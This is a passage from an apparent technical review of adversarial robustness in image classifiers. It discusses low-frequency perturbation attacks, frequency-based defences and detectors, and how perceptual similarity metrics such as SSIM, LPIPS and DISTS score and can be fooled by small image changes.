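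*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) traces the assumption that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency to the idea that any change people can't see must be high-frequency. Some early success with blur and JPEG compression as defences, mostly in tests on CIFAR-10, seemed to confirm this. Yin and colleagues had already explained why such defences shouldn't hold. An ordinary network makes errors under waves of almost every frequency, so if a defence removes the high frequencies, an attacker can search the remaining ones.

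Some newer defences still assume that attacks do the least damage at low frequencies. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses an image generator to rebuild an attacked picture from a noisy copy. In its experiments, adversarial damage grew with frequency, so at every step the method copies the strengths of the low-frequency waves from the attacked picture into the rebuilt one. *MANI-Pure* (2025) does the same. Against ordinary noise attacks, this preserves content that would otherwise be lost. But a brightness shift changes the strength of the zero-frequency wave, so the defence would copy the shift into the cleaned picture.

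### What a noise detector measures

Detection is a more modest aim than defence, since a detector only has to flag attacked pictures. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, proposes a detector that needs neither training nor access to the classifier. It computes one number for each picture:

$$T(x) = \frac{(Gu)^\top P\,(Gu)}{\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}^2}.$$

Here u is the greyscale picture with a one-pixel border, G is a "mimetic" operator, which computes slopes on the pixel grid, and P is a set of weights. T is the total squared slope divided by the total squared pixel value. Fine noise raises T because it makes neighbouring pixels differ all over the picture.

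Corbino tested the detector on one photograph of peppers, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moved every pixel value by the full limit in a single gradient step, multiplied T by between 4.1 and 5.0, depending on the version of G. PGD multiplied it by 1.9 to 2.2. The classifier labelled the peppers "doormat" after FGSM and "maraca" after PGD. A smooth control pattern, made of sine waves with the same maximum change, left T within 1% of its original value. The changes to two neighbouring pixels can differ by 32 of the 256 brightness levels in the FGSM pattern, but by less than one level in the control.

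For the four-pixel row from earlier, the same calculation gives T = 0.30, using plain differences between neighbours as the slopes. Alternating noise of 0.05 raises T to 0.46. A brightness shift of 0.1 lowers it to 0.22, halving the contrast about the mean lowers it to 0.09, and blur lowers it to 0.05. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor leaves T unchanged. A detector that flags high values of T would therefore miss the brightness shift, the contrast reduction, the blur and the scaling.

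A single photograph can't show how often the detector would wrongly flag an unaltered picture of gravel or fur. The control is a fixed pattern and not an attack, so it demonstrates a blind spot without showing that anyone can exploit it. Corbino accepts that an attacker who knows about T can lower it, though the attack would then succeed less often or need a larger change to the image.

### Four masks of equal size

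In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked real defences with smooth perturbations. They compared four equal-sized sets of DCT coefficients to test whether a smaller search space could explain Guo and colleagues' results.

Sharma and colleagues used images 299 pixels wide. In the main comparison, the low mask kept the 128 by 128 block of lowest-frequency coefficients, which is 18.3% of the total. The high mask kept the same number of the highest-frequency coefficients, in an L-shaped strip about 29 coefficients wide. The middle mask removed equal numbers from both ends, leaving a band from roughly the 191st to the 230th frequency. The random mask kept randomly chosen rows and columns, and its results are averages over three draws. They repeated the comparison with masks that kept as many coefficients as square blocks 256, 64 and 32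 coefficients wide.

Sharma and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD that had won the attack contest at NeurIPS 2017. They allowed changes of 16/255 and either one or ten steps when any wrong label would do, and changes of 32/255 and ten steps when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

The targets included the four leading defences from the same competition. All four had relied on one adversarially trained network, an Inception-ResNet-v2, and had put a different cleaning step in front of it:

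- a trained denoiser (the winner)
- random resizing and padding
- shearing, shifting, zooming and rotating
- median smoothing

When the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network, the low mask raised the success rates of the one-step and targeted attacks. It didn't help the ten-step untargeted attack, which already succeeded consistently without a mask. The mask had a much larger effect when Sharma and colleagues prepared the perturbations on this network and then switched on the cleaning steps. Masked attacks then beat unrestricted ones by a wide margin in every setting, and the winning denoiser gave no protection. The mask also improved untargeted transfer from other networks to the defended ones, but targeted transfer failed with or without it.

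The low-frequency mask outperformed the other three masks throughout. A smaller search space does not seem to explain this, because the random mask should then have worked equally well. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same pattern of results as the low-frequency mask.

Sharma and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to generate low-frequency perturbations, which fooled these defended networks about as often as they fooled NASNet, an undefended network. The defended networks had looked much safer when the perturbations were not restricted to low frequencies.

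The perturbations called "low-frequency" here can still include fairly fine detail. Sharma and colleagues compared individual networks using the 128-wide block, whose highest-frequency waves have stripes only 2.3 pixels wide. The middle mask starts at stripes of about 1.6 pixels, which most people would call fine detail. The experiment is strong evidence that the defences had learned to resist specifically the finest detail, but weaker evidence about smooth changes in brightness over larger areas.

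### Undefended networks, small pictures and visible patches

The low-frequency mask gave no advantage against undefended networks. With full access to NASNet, the unrestricted attack did better, as it had in Guo and colleagues' white-box test, and the mask didn't improve transfer between undefended networks either. Low-frequency attacks were about equally effective against defended and undefended networks. They beat the unrestricted attack on defended networks because the defences had weakened it.

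On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies made it less effective. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with full access to it, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The success rate was 54.6% with all 32 by 32 frequencies available, and fell to 48.1% with a block 24 wide, 46.4% with 16, 37.0% with 8 and 26.5% with 4. This network mislabels 12.9% of unaltered test pictures, so if the rates include those errors, the attack with the smallest block added only about 14 percentage points. The success rate of attacks transferred from a second adversarially trained network also fell, from 38.1% to 20.0%.

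Sharma and colleagues suggest that pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are too small to have a rich frequency spectrum. Maiya and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the content of the two datasets, because networks they trained on shrunken ImageNet pictures still showed the ImageNet pattern of sensitivity. Either way, a result from one dataset may not hold for the other.

The successful low-frequency perturbations were also visible. At 16/255, Sharma and colleagues could see them whenever the block was 128 wide or smaller, while unrestricted noise of the same size was imperceptible. The perturbations did not hide what the pictures showed, and a woman in one of them was still easy to recognise. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, likewise object that people easily notice such perturbations even when the norm is small. Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency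 perturbations imperceptible on ImageNet, but their usual limit there was 4/255, a quarter of the competition's. These attacks therefore produce adversarial examples in the sense used here, but not in the stricter sense that requires invisibility.

### Hard to defend, or rarely practised?

Sharma and colleagues left two explanations open. Low-frequency perturbations may be intrinsically hard to defend against, or adversarial training may rarely produce them, so the network gets little training on them.

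Yin and colleagues also ran the single-wave test from their Fourier analysis on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network was again weak at almost every frequency except the very lowest. Adversarial training and training on random Gaussian noise both made networks far more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. When random noise was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. That noise typically changed each pixel value by 0.25, eight times the customary limit for CIFAR-10, so the result is only weak evidence about smooth perturbations within the limit.

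Yin and colleagues also measured accuracy on common corruptions of CIFAR-10, averaged over five strengths:

| Change | Ordinary training | Training on Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |

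They conclude that both kinds of training trade robustness to low-frequency changes for robustness to high-frequency ones. The table clearly supports this for training with Gaussian noise. The evidence is weaker for adversarial training, because that network was less accurate to begin with. Contrast changes lowered its accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 14 for the ordinary network, and brightness changes hardly lowered it at all. Only fog reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary network's, by 15 points compared with 6.

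Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising pictures in fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but that low frequencies hold most of the information it needs to recognise the object.

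Maiya and colleagues tested the second explanation by restricting the perturbations used in adversarial training to chosen frequencies. Networks trained on low-frequency perturbations became robust to low-frequency attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This result is compatible with that of Yin and colleagues, whose fog-noise network also improved against low-frequency waves, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. The fog-noise network failed on real fog, which does more to a picture than add random waves.

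Low frequencies can be defended. When Maiya and colleagues gave them more weight in adversarial training on ImageNet, robustness rose but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell. With 90% of the weight on low frequencies, robustness dropped steeply too, apparently because the network was no longer trained against the middle of the spectrum.

An experiment in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain this weakness. For each frequency band, they measured the margin, which is the length of the shortest perturbation in that band that changes the label. An ordinary ImageNet network had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. When they trained new networks on pictures with the low and high frequencies swapped, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. A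 network is therefore easiest to fool in the frequencies it uses to tell the classes apart, and in ordinary photographs these are mostly the low ones.

There is less support for the claim that training rarely produces low-frequency perturbations. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues recorded the perturbations during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found almost all of their energy at low frequencies from the start, but the margins still grew most at high frequencies. On ImageNet, Maiya and colleagues found that even an ordinary network was most sensitive at low to middle frequencies, and that adversarial training made it more robust at all frequencies.

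Neither result rules out the explanation for the network that Sharma and colleagues attacked. Its makers had trained it partly on perturbations computed against other, fixed networks, so those perturbations could not fully adapt as the defence improved. That network may well have had too little training on low-frequency perturbations, even if PGD training in general does not have this problem.

### Robust networks in 2025 and 2026

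Chen and colleagues gradually removed the high frequencies from finished adversarial examples. For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the low-frequency part of an attacked picture was as harmless as that of the original, and the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. For adversarially trained networks, the low and middle frequencies already did damage. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that PGD perturbations against such a network are concentrated in the low frequencies, much as natural pictures are. However, using only low frequencies can weaken an attack. Sharma and colleagues lost half of their successes on the same dataset by doing so.

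Chen and colleagues found that vision transformers are vulnerable at low and middle frequencies even without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that PGD perturbations rely less on high frequencies against an ordinary ImageNet transformer than against its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Perturbations against that ImageNet transformer relied more on middle frequencies than those against the other two ImageNet models compared, one of which was adversarially trained. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD confined to low frequencies succeeded against a vision-language model 79% of the time, and random noise was about equally disruptive whether it was low-frequency, high-frequency or both. A defence that covers only low or only high frequencies would leave such models vulnerable.

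In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing a frequency band in advance. They represent a perturbation as a combination of many short waves, each with its own position, frequency and direction, and limit its size in that representation. Their attack outperformed the pixel-based and frequency-based attacks they compared it with, including on adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. The most damaging perturbation for a robust network may therefore mix smooth and fine patterns.

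Resisting smooth changes of colour can also make a network more sensitive to fine noise. Xie, He and Fang (2026) explain this in *TaFD* with g, the gradient of the loss at a picture. To keep the classes apart, the network must respond to some direction u by at least C, so g must have a Euclidean length of at least C/‖u‖. Resisting small colour shifts requires g to have no component along the colour directions V. Only the part of u outside V, whose length is dist(u, V), then counts, so the minimum length of g becomes C/dist(u, V). If half of u's squared length lies in V, this minimum is 1.41 times as large, and a longer gradient makes the network more sensitive to noise. The argument covers only very small changes and assumes that C stays fixed.

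In Xie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, existing methods for training against several attacks at once also tended to protect against only one kind. RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy under L-infinity noise but 2.9% under an attack that recolours the whole picture, while MNG kept 4.7% under noise and 30.3% under recolouring. Xie and colleagues' own method predicts the type of attack from the picture's frequency spectrum and applies different filters accordingly. It kept 13.6% under noise and 37.4% under recolouring, which is better than MNG under both attacks but only about half of RAMP's accuracy under noise.

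## Measuring how similar the changed image is to the original

Most papers on smooth attacks report one or more similarity measures in addition to Lp norms. These measures score changes in lighting quite differently, so how subtle an attack appears depends on the measure. Full-reference measures compare the altered image with the original, while no-reference measures use only the altered image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports seven full-reference measures and two no-reference measures. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures because individual measures can give conflicting results for the same adversarial image.

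### Pixel error and structural similarity

The simplest full-reference measure is the mean squared error (MSE). The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For an original with N pixel values $x_i$ and an altered picture with values $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

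where L is the largest possible pixel value, here 1. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every pixel value moves by 0.1, the MSE is 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 dB, whether the result is a brightness shift or noise. Both measures follow directly from the L2 norm and ignore the arrangement of the perturbation just as it does.

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed SSIM to take arrangement into account. They reasoned that the light from a surface is the product of the illumination and the surface's reflectance, while the structure of the objects in a scene doesn't depend on the illumination. A good measure should therefore compare brightness, contrast and structure separately. SSIM does this in small windows and averages the results over the picture. With the usual settings, the score for one window is

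$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}.$$

Here μ is the mean of a window, σ² is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or nearly uniform. For pixel values from 0 to 1, $C_1=0.01^2=0.0001$ and $C_2=0.03^2=0.0009$.

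Take a window with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. A brightness shift of 0.1 raises the mean to 0.6 and changes nothing else, so the second factor is 1 and the score is

$$\frac{2(0.5)(0.6)+0.0001}{0.5^2+0.6^2+0.0001}=\frac{0.6001}{0.6101}\approx 0.98.$$

Now add noise with the same mean squared error instead. If the noise has a mean of zero and no correlation with the picture, the window's mean stays at 0.5, its variance doubles to 0.02 and the covariance remains 0.01. The first factor is 1, and the score is

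$$\frac{2(0.01)+0.0009}{0.01+0.02+0.0009}=\frac{0.0209}{0.0309}\approx 0.68.$$

The table adds three more changes with the same error. The original window has a variance of 0.01 in every row.

| Change to the window | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift, mean from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 20 dB | 0.98 |
| Brightness shift, mean from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 dB | 0.80 |
| Contrast doubled about the mean of 0.5 | 0.01 | 20 dB | 0.80 |
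| Uncorrelated noise, mean 0.5 | 0.01 | 20 dB | 0.68 |
| Contrast removed, leaving even grey | 0.01 | 20 dB | 0.08 |

The same ordering appears on a real photograph. Wang, Bovik and colleagues altered a picture of a boat in five ways, each giving a PSNR of about 25 dB. The brightness shift had an SSIM of 0.990, the contrast stretch 0.917, scattered black and white pixels 0.775, blur 0.705 and JPEG compression 0.695.

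An attack that changes brightness therefore compares much better by SSIM than by PSNR. For the window above to score as low as the noisy one, its mean would have to fall by about 0.3, which would give nine times the squared error. The advantage is much smaller in dark pictures, because the first factor depends mainly on the ratio between the two means, and a shift from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the mean. Blur has no such advantage, so a brightness attack can have a far better SSIM score than a blur attack with the same PSNR.

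People can notice a change even when the SSIM is high. Wang, Bovik and colleagues point out that a viewer easily sees the difference in the contrast-stretched boat image. It scores well because applying a simple formula to each pixel would nearly restore the original. They designed SSIM to measure quality, which a visible change does not necessarily reduce. An SSIM of 0.98 for a brightness attack shows that the picture's structure survived, but calling the attack imperceptible requires other evidence.

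### Several scales, and colour

MS-SSIM, the multi-scale version, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the picture, each half the width of the one before. With five scales,

$$\text{MS-SSIM}=l_5^{\,0.1333}\prod_{j=1}^{5}(cs_j)^{w_j},$$

where $l$ is the first factor of SSIM, $cs$ is the second, and the weights $w_j$ from the finest scale to the coarsest are 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333. The finest scale counts for little, so very fine noise lowers the score less than it would lower SSIM. Brightness enters only once, at the coarsest scale, and with a small exponent. If every window in a picture were like the one in the example, the shift from 0.5 to 0.6 would score 0.998. Even the shift from 0.1 to 0.2 would score 0.97. MS-SSIM is thus almost useless for telling a mild brightness attack from a strong one.

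Measures of colour difference start from a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look about equally large. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defined one with a lightness L\* from 0 to 100, a red–green axis a\* and a yellow–blue axis b\*. The original difference is the ordinary distance in that space:

$$\Delta E_{ab}=\sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2+(\Delta a^*)^2+(\Delta b^*)^2}.$$

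CIEDE2000 is a corrected version that works with lightness, chroma (how vivid a colour is) and hue:

$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\right)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}.$$

The weights S depend on the colours compared, and $R_T$ is a correction that matters mainly for blues. For a grey pixel, only the first term remains. Raising the pixel's value from 0.5 to 0.6 in an ordinary image file gives a difference of 8.9, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2, which SSIM penalises heavily, gives 8.1. Researchers compute the difference at each pixel and average the results, so noise that moves every grey pixel up or down by 0.1 gets roughly the same value as a uniform shift of 0.1.

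### Measures taken from neural networks

To compute LPIPS, one feeds both pictures to an image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG and compares what its layers produce. At each position (h, w) of layer l, the network holds a list of numbers, which LPIPS scales to unit length. With $\hat f$ for the scaled lists and $w_l$ for a weight on each entry,

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot\left(\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\right)\right\|_2^2,$$

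where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the layer. The weights come from training on human judgments. People saw an original patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version that looked closer.

DISTS also uses a network's layers, but it applies a formula like SSIM's to each whole feature map i, the grid of numbers that one filter produces:

$$\mathrm{DISTS}(x,y)=1-\sum_i\left(\alpha_i\,\frac{2\mu_x^i\mu_y^i+c_1}{(\mu_x^i)^2+(\mu_y^i)^2+c_1}+\beta_i\,\frac{2\sigma_{xy}^i+c_2}{(\sigma_x^i)^2+(\sigma_y^i)^2+c_2}\right).$$

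The weights α and β sum to 1, so identical pictures score 0. The first fraction compares only averages over the map, so two photographs of grass can score as similar even if no blade is in the same place.

Neither score has a threshold at which a change becomes invisible. In *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 gave an average LPIPS of 0.09 and an average SSIM of 0.85. At 16/255 they were 0.24 and 0.63, and at 32/255 they were 0.40 and 0.47. *RAID* does not call even the weakest of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS is evidence only of low measured distortion.

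### Scoring naturalness without the original

NIQE and PIQE need no original. Both start by normalising each pixel's brightness I with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its surroundings:

$$\hat I=\frac{I-\mu}{\sigma+C}.$$

In undistorted photographs, the normalised values follow a characteristic distribution, which noise and blur disturb. For NIQE, one computes a set of statistics for many patches of the picture and summarises them by an average $\nu_1$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_1$. The score is the distance from the same summary for a collection of undistorted photographs:

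$$\mathrm{NIQE}=\sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^{\top}\left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)}.$$

PIQE needs no collection of photographs. It divides the picture into small blocks, ignores the nearly uniform ones and gives each of the remaining K blocks a distortion value $D_k$ that measures visible artefacts or noise. The score is $(\sum_k D_k+1)/(K+1)$, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lower scores are better for both measures.

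NIQE and PIQE subtract the local mean, which removes a brightness shift completely, and divide by the local standard deviation, which removes most of a contrast change. A visibly washed-out photograph should therefore get almost the same scores as the original, provided no pixels reach the minimum or maximum value. These scores are useful for finding noise, compression and blur, but they are not very informative for lighting attacks because a good score is almost guaranteed.

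No-reference scores do have one advantage when there is no true original. NatADiff, one of the attacks compared in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, generates a new picture from a class label, so a full-reference score for it compares two different pictures of the same class.

### Which frequencies people see best

Most of these formulas contain no model of the eye. Vision scientists have spent decades measuring the faintest patterns people can detect, usually with gratings of light and dark stripes. The contrast sensitivity function summarises the results. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) describes it as giving the smallest contrast an observer can detect on a uniform background. Sensitivity is one divided by that contrast. The paper's version of the function combines measurements from 18 studies and also covers colour, brightness,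 flicker, pattern size and position in the visual field.

Frequency here means the number of light-and-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, report that sensitivity peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree and declines on both sides. The optics of the eye limit sensitivity to fine stripes. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the decline at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells in the visual system suppress one another, so a gradual change of light produces only a weak response.

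DCT indices convert easily to this unit. The wave with index j makes j/2 cycles across the picture, so if the picture spans θ degrees, its frequency is

$$f=\frac{j}{2\theta}\ \text{cycles per degree}.$$

A picture 10.5 centimetres wide, seen from 60 centimetres, spans 10 degrees. Index 32 is then 1.6 cycles per degree and index 128 is 6.4. People see best between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, which corresponds to indices 40 to 80. A block of the lowest 128 frequencies, like the one Sharma and colleagues used against defended networks, contains that whole range, which fits their report that the patterns were visible. A gradient that fades once from one side of the picture to the other has index 1, or 0.05 cycles per degree, far below that range.

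"Low-frequency" in an attack paper means low compared with the pixel grid. Human vision can be most sensitive to these same frequencies, depending on the viewing distance. Guo and colleagues' block at r = 1/8 ends at index 27 on a picture 224 pixels wide. If that picture spans 10 degrees, the block ends at about 1.4 cycles per degree. On a monitor with 60 pixels per degree, the picture spans only 3.7 degrees, and the block ends at 3.6 cycles per degree. Stepping back can therefore make parts of a smooth pattern easier to see.

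The decline in sensitivity at low frequencies does not apply to colour. Ashraf and colleagues model sensitivity to red–green and yellow–violet patterns as flat at low frequencies, because inhibition is much weaker for these patterns. A gradual change from pinkish to greenish across an image is therefore not harder to see because of its low frequency, as a gradual change from light to dark would be.

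The contrast sensitivity function applies to faint patterns on a plain background, but attacks often add stronger patterns to detailed photographs. A single wave with an amplitude of 16/255 around mid-grey has a contrast of about 0.27, far above the detection threshold at peak sensitivity, which is around 0.01 or lower. Image content can also hide a pattern. This effect, called contrast masking, is why noise is harder to see on gravel than on sky.

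### Testing metrics as if they were observers

Hammou and colleagues ran classic vision experiments on 34 image and video metrics, using each metric's score in place of a person's answer. In the detection test, they compared a plain grey field with the same field plus a Gabor patch, a small grating that fades out at its edges. They varied the patch's frequency and contrast and checked whether each metric's score followed the human threshold. The masking tests added the patch to a background that already contained either a grating or random noise.

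They summarised each of these tests with an alignment score, the correlation between the metric's output and how far the patch was above or below the human threshold. A perfect match scores 1. In the matching test, they looked for the contrast at which the metric gave a grating of a given frequency the same score as a reference grating at 5 cycles per degree, and compared it with the contrast people had chosen in a 1975 experiment. A lower error means a closer match.

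| Metric | Detection | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise | Matching error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

ColorVideoVDP explicitly models early human vision. Its detection score is unsurprising because it is built on castleCSF, which also supplied the human thresholds for that test. PSNR is a better baseline because it responds equally to all frequencies. A metric that scores below PSNR's 0.43 on detection therefore follows the human curve less closely than a formula with no model of frequency. LPIPS and DISTS both score below 0.43, and SSIM scores far below it.

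SSIM did badly because it responds most strongly to the highest frequencies. On a plain grey image, noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.02 gives a window an SSIM of about 0.69. A slow wave of the same height barely varies within a window, so it acts there almost like a brightness shift, and a shift of 0.02 scores 0.999. Hammou and colleagues conclude that SSIM overstates fine distortions and understates those at middle frequencies, which people see best. SSIM therefore gives smooth attacks a second advantage, on top of the one for brightness shifts. MS-SSIM corrects much of the problem and, like human vision, responds most strongly to middle frequencies.

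LPIPS scored by far the best of the common image metrics on masking, although it had not been trained on such tests. SSIM did little better than PSNR. SSIM's formula does include a kind of masking, since the window's variance appears in the denominator. But the constant $C_2$ outweighs that variance until the background's standard deviation reaches about 0.02, or five of the 256 brightness levels. This may be why the tests found so little masking in SSIM.

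No metric reproduced the results of the matching experiment. People need more contrast to match faint patterns at very low or very high frequencies, but this difference almost disappears for strong patterns, so that stripes of equal contrast look about equally strong at any width. Vision scientists call this contrast constancy. Across frequencies, PSNR's curve is flat at every contrast, while MS-SSIM's is about equally curved at every contrast. A metric tuned to the threshold of vision can therefore misjudge plainly visible patterns, which many smooth attacks produce.

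In the colour tests, CIEDE2000 responded much more to light–dark contrast than to colour contrast of the same apparent strength, while LPIPS and DISTS generally overstated colour contrast. CIEDE2000 would therefore tend to give a tinting attack a lower difference score than a brightening attack that looks equally strong, and LPIPS would tend to do the opposite.

Similarity is also harder to measure near the limit of visibility. The just-noticeable difference, which is the amount of distortion an observer detects half of the time, depends on the display, the viewing distance and the lighting, as Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025) stress in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*. They also note that developers usually calibrate metrics on a wide range of image quality, so the scores tend to level off for nearly perfect images. Attack papers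 often use scores in that range to argue that one nearly invisible perturbation is less visible than another.

### Do large vision models see contrast as people do?

LPIPS relies on older classifiers. Larger models trained on far more pictures might come closer to human vision, and Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested 45 of them. These included versions of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels, and of OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures and captions. The tests were much the same, nine in all. To get a difference between two pictures, Cai and colleagues took the angle between the features F that the model computed for each:

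$$S_{ac}=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\|F_T\|\,\|F_R\|}.$$

Cai and colleagues found that DINOv2 was the closest to human vision overall, mainly because of its masking results. Its eight versions scored between 0.72 and 0.95 when a grating hid the patch, and between 0.80 and 0.98 when noise did. A control without an encoder scored 0.51 and 0.67 on the same two tests. The researchers suggest that a model can learn masking from natural pictures because these are full of patterns that mask one another, while barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds are rare.

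The results for detection were poor. On light–dark gratings, the DINOv2 versions scored between 0.40 and 0.53, and only one beat the 0.47 scored by the control, which uses no model. On contrast constancy, the control did better than all but one version by Cai and colleagues' own error measure, although they report that DINOv2 roughly follows human contrast constancy. These models have evidently learned something about masking, but there is little sign that their features improve on the control in the other two tests.

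Many of the models responded less to low frequencies than to middle ones, as people do. Cai and colleagues took this as a possible sign that training had made the models partly insensitive to lighting. A distance based on such a model would be small for gradual changes in light across an image. However, the models match human vision only loosely. SD-VAE, the encoder of Stable Diffusion, loses far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do.

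### Fooling the measure itself

LPIPS contains a neural network, which an adversarial perturbation can disturb like any other. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily this happens. They took 12,227 sets, each containing an original patch and two distorted versions, for which every human judge had picked the same version as closer to the original. They then altered the closer version with PGD until the metric ranked it as less similar than the other. They limited the changes to about four of the 256 brightness levels and checked by eye that they were imperceptible.

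The table includes only the sets for which the metric matched people's judgments before the attack. The last column gives results for an attack that changes one pixel of a 64-by-64 patch and uses only the metric's output.

| Metric | Agreed with people at first | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
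| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than the older measures but was also easier to fool. PGD reversed 24% of the rankings made by L2 distance, which uses no neural network, presumably because some pairs were so close that any extra change decided the order. Some reversals are therefore not specific to network-based measures. Compared with L2, DISTS held up well under PGD, though not against the one-pixel attack.

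An attacker can fool a metric without access to it. Ghildyal and Liu prepared 2,726 patches against the AlexNet version of LPIPS by shifting pixels slightly and then applying 20 steps of PGD. The same patches reversed 43% of the correct rankings by the VGG version, 33% of those by DISTS, 26% of those by SSIM and 12% of those by the L2 distance.

In these main tests, an invisible change made the metric report too large a difference. This error could count against an attack on a classifier, because a perturbation that transfers well between networks may also disturb the network inside LPIPS and get a worse score than its appearance deserves. An attacker who wants a visible change to pass as small needs the opposite error. Some attacks use LPIPS to limit the perturbation during the search. Such a search can exploit weaknesses in the metric as well as in the classifier, so a low LPIPS score from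 it is weaker evidence of similarity than the same score from an attack that never used the metric.

Distances based on larger models fail more completely under attack. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested models on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments about which of two pictures is more like a third. DINO's choices matched the human answers 90.2% of the time, but only 1.1% of the time after the third picture was perturbed by at most 4/255 per pixel value. A large CLIP model fell from 81.7% to zero. Random guessing would score 50%, so the attacker could make the models choose the wrong picture almost every time.

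Adversarial training helps here as well. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applied it to LPIPS, though Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues found that the gain in robustness came at a considerable cost in agreement with people. They instead trained the image encoder φ of an existing model to keep its original output $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ under attack, by minimising

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\right\|_2^2.$$

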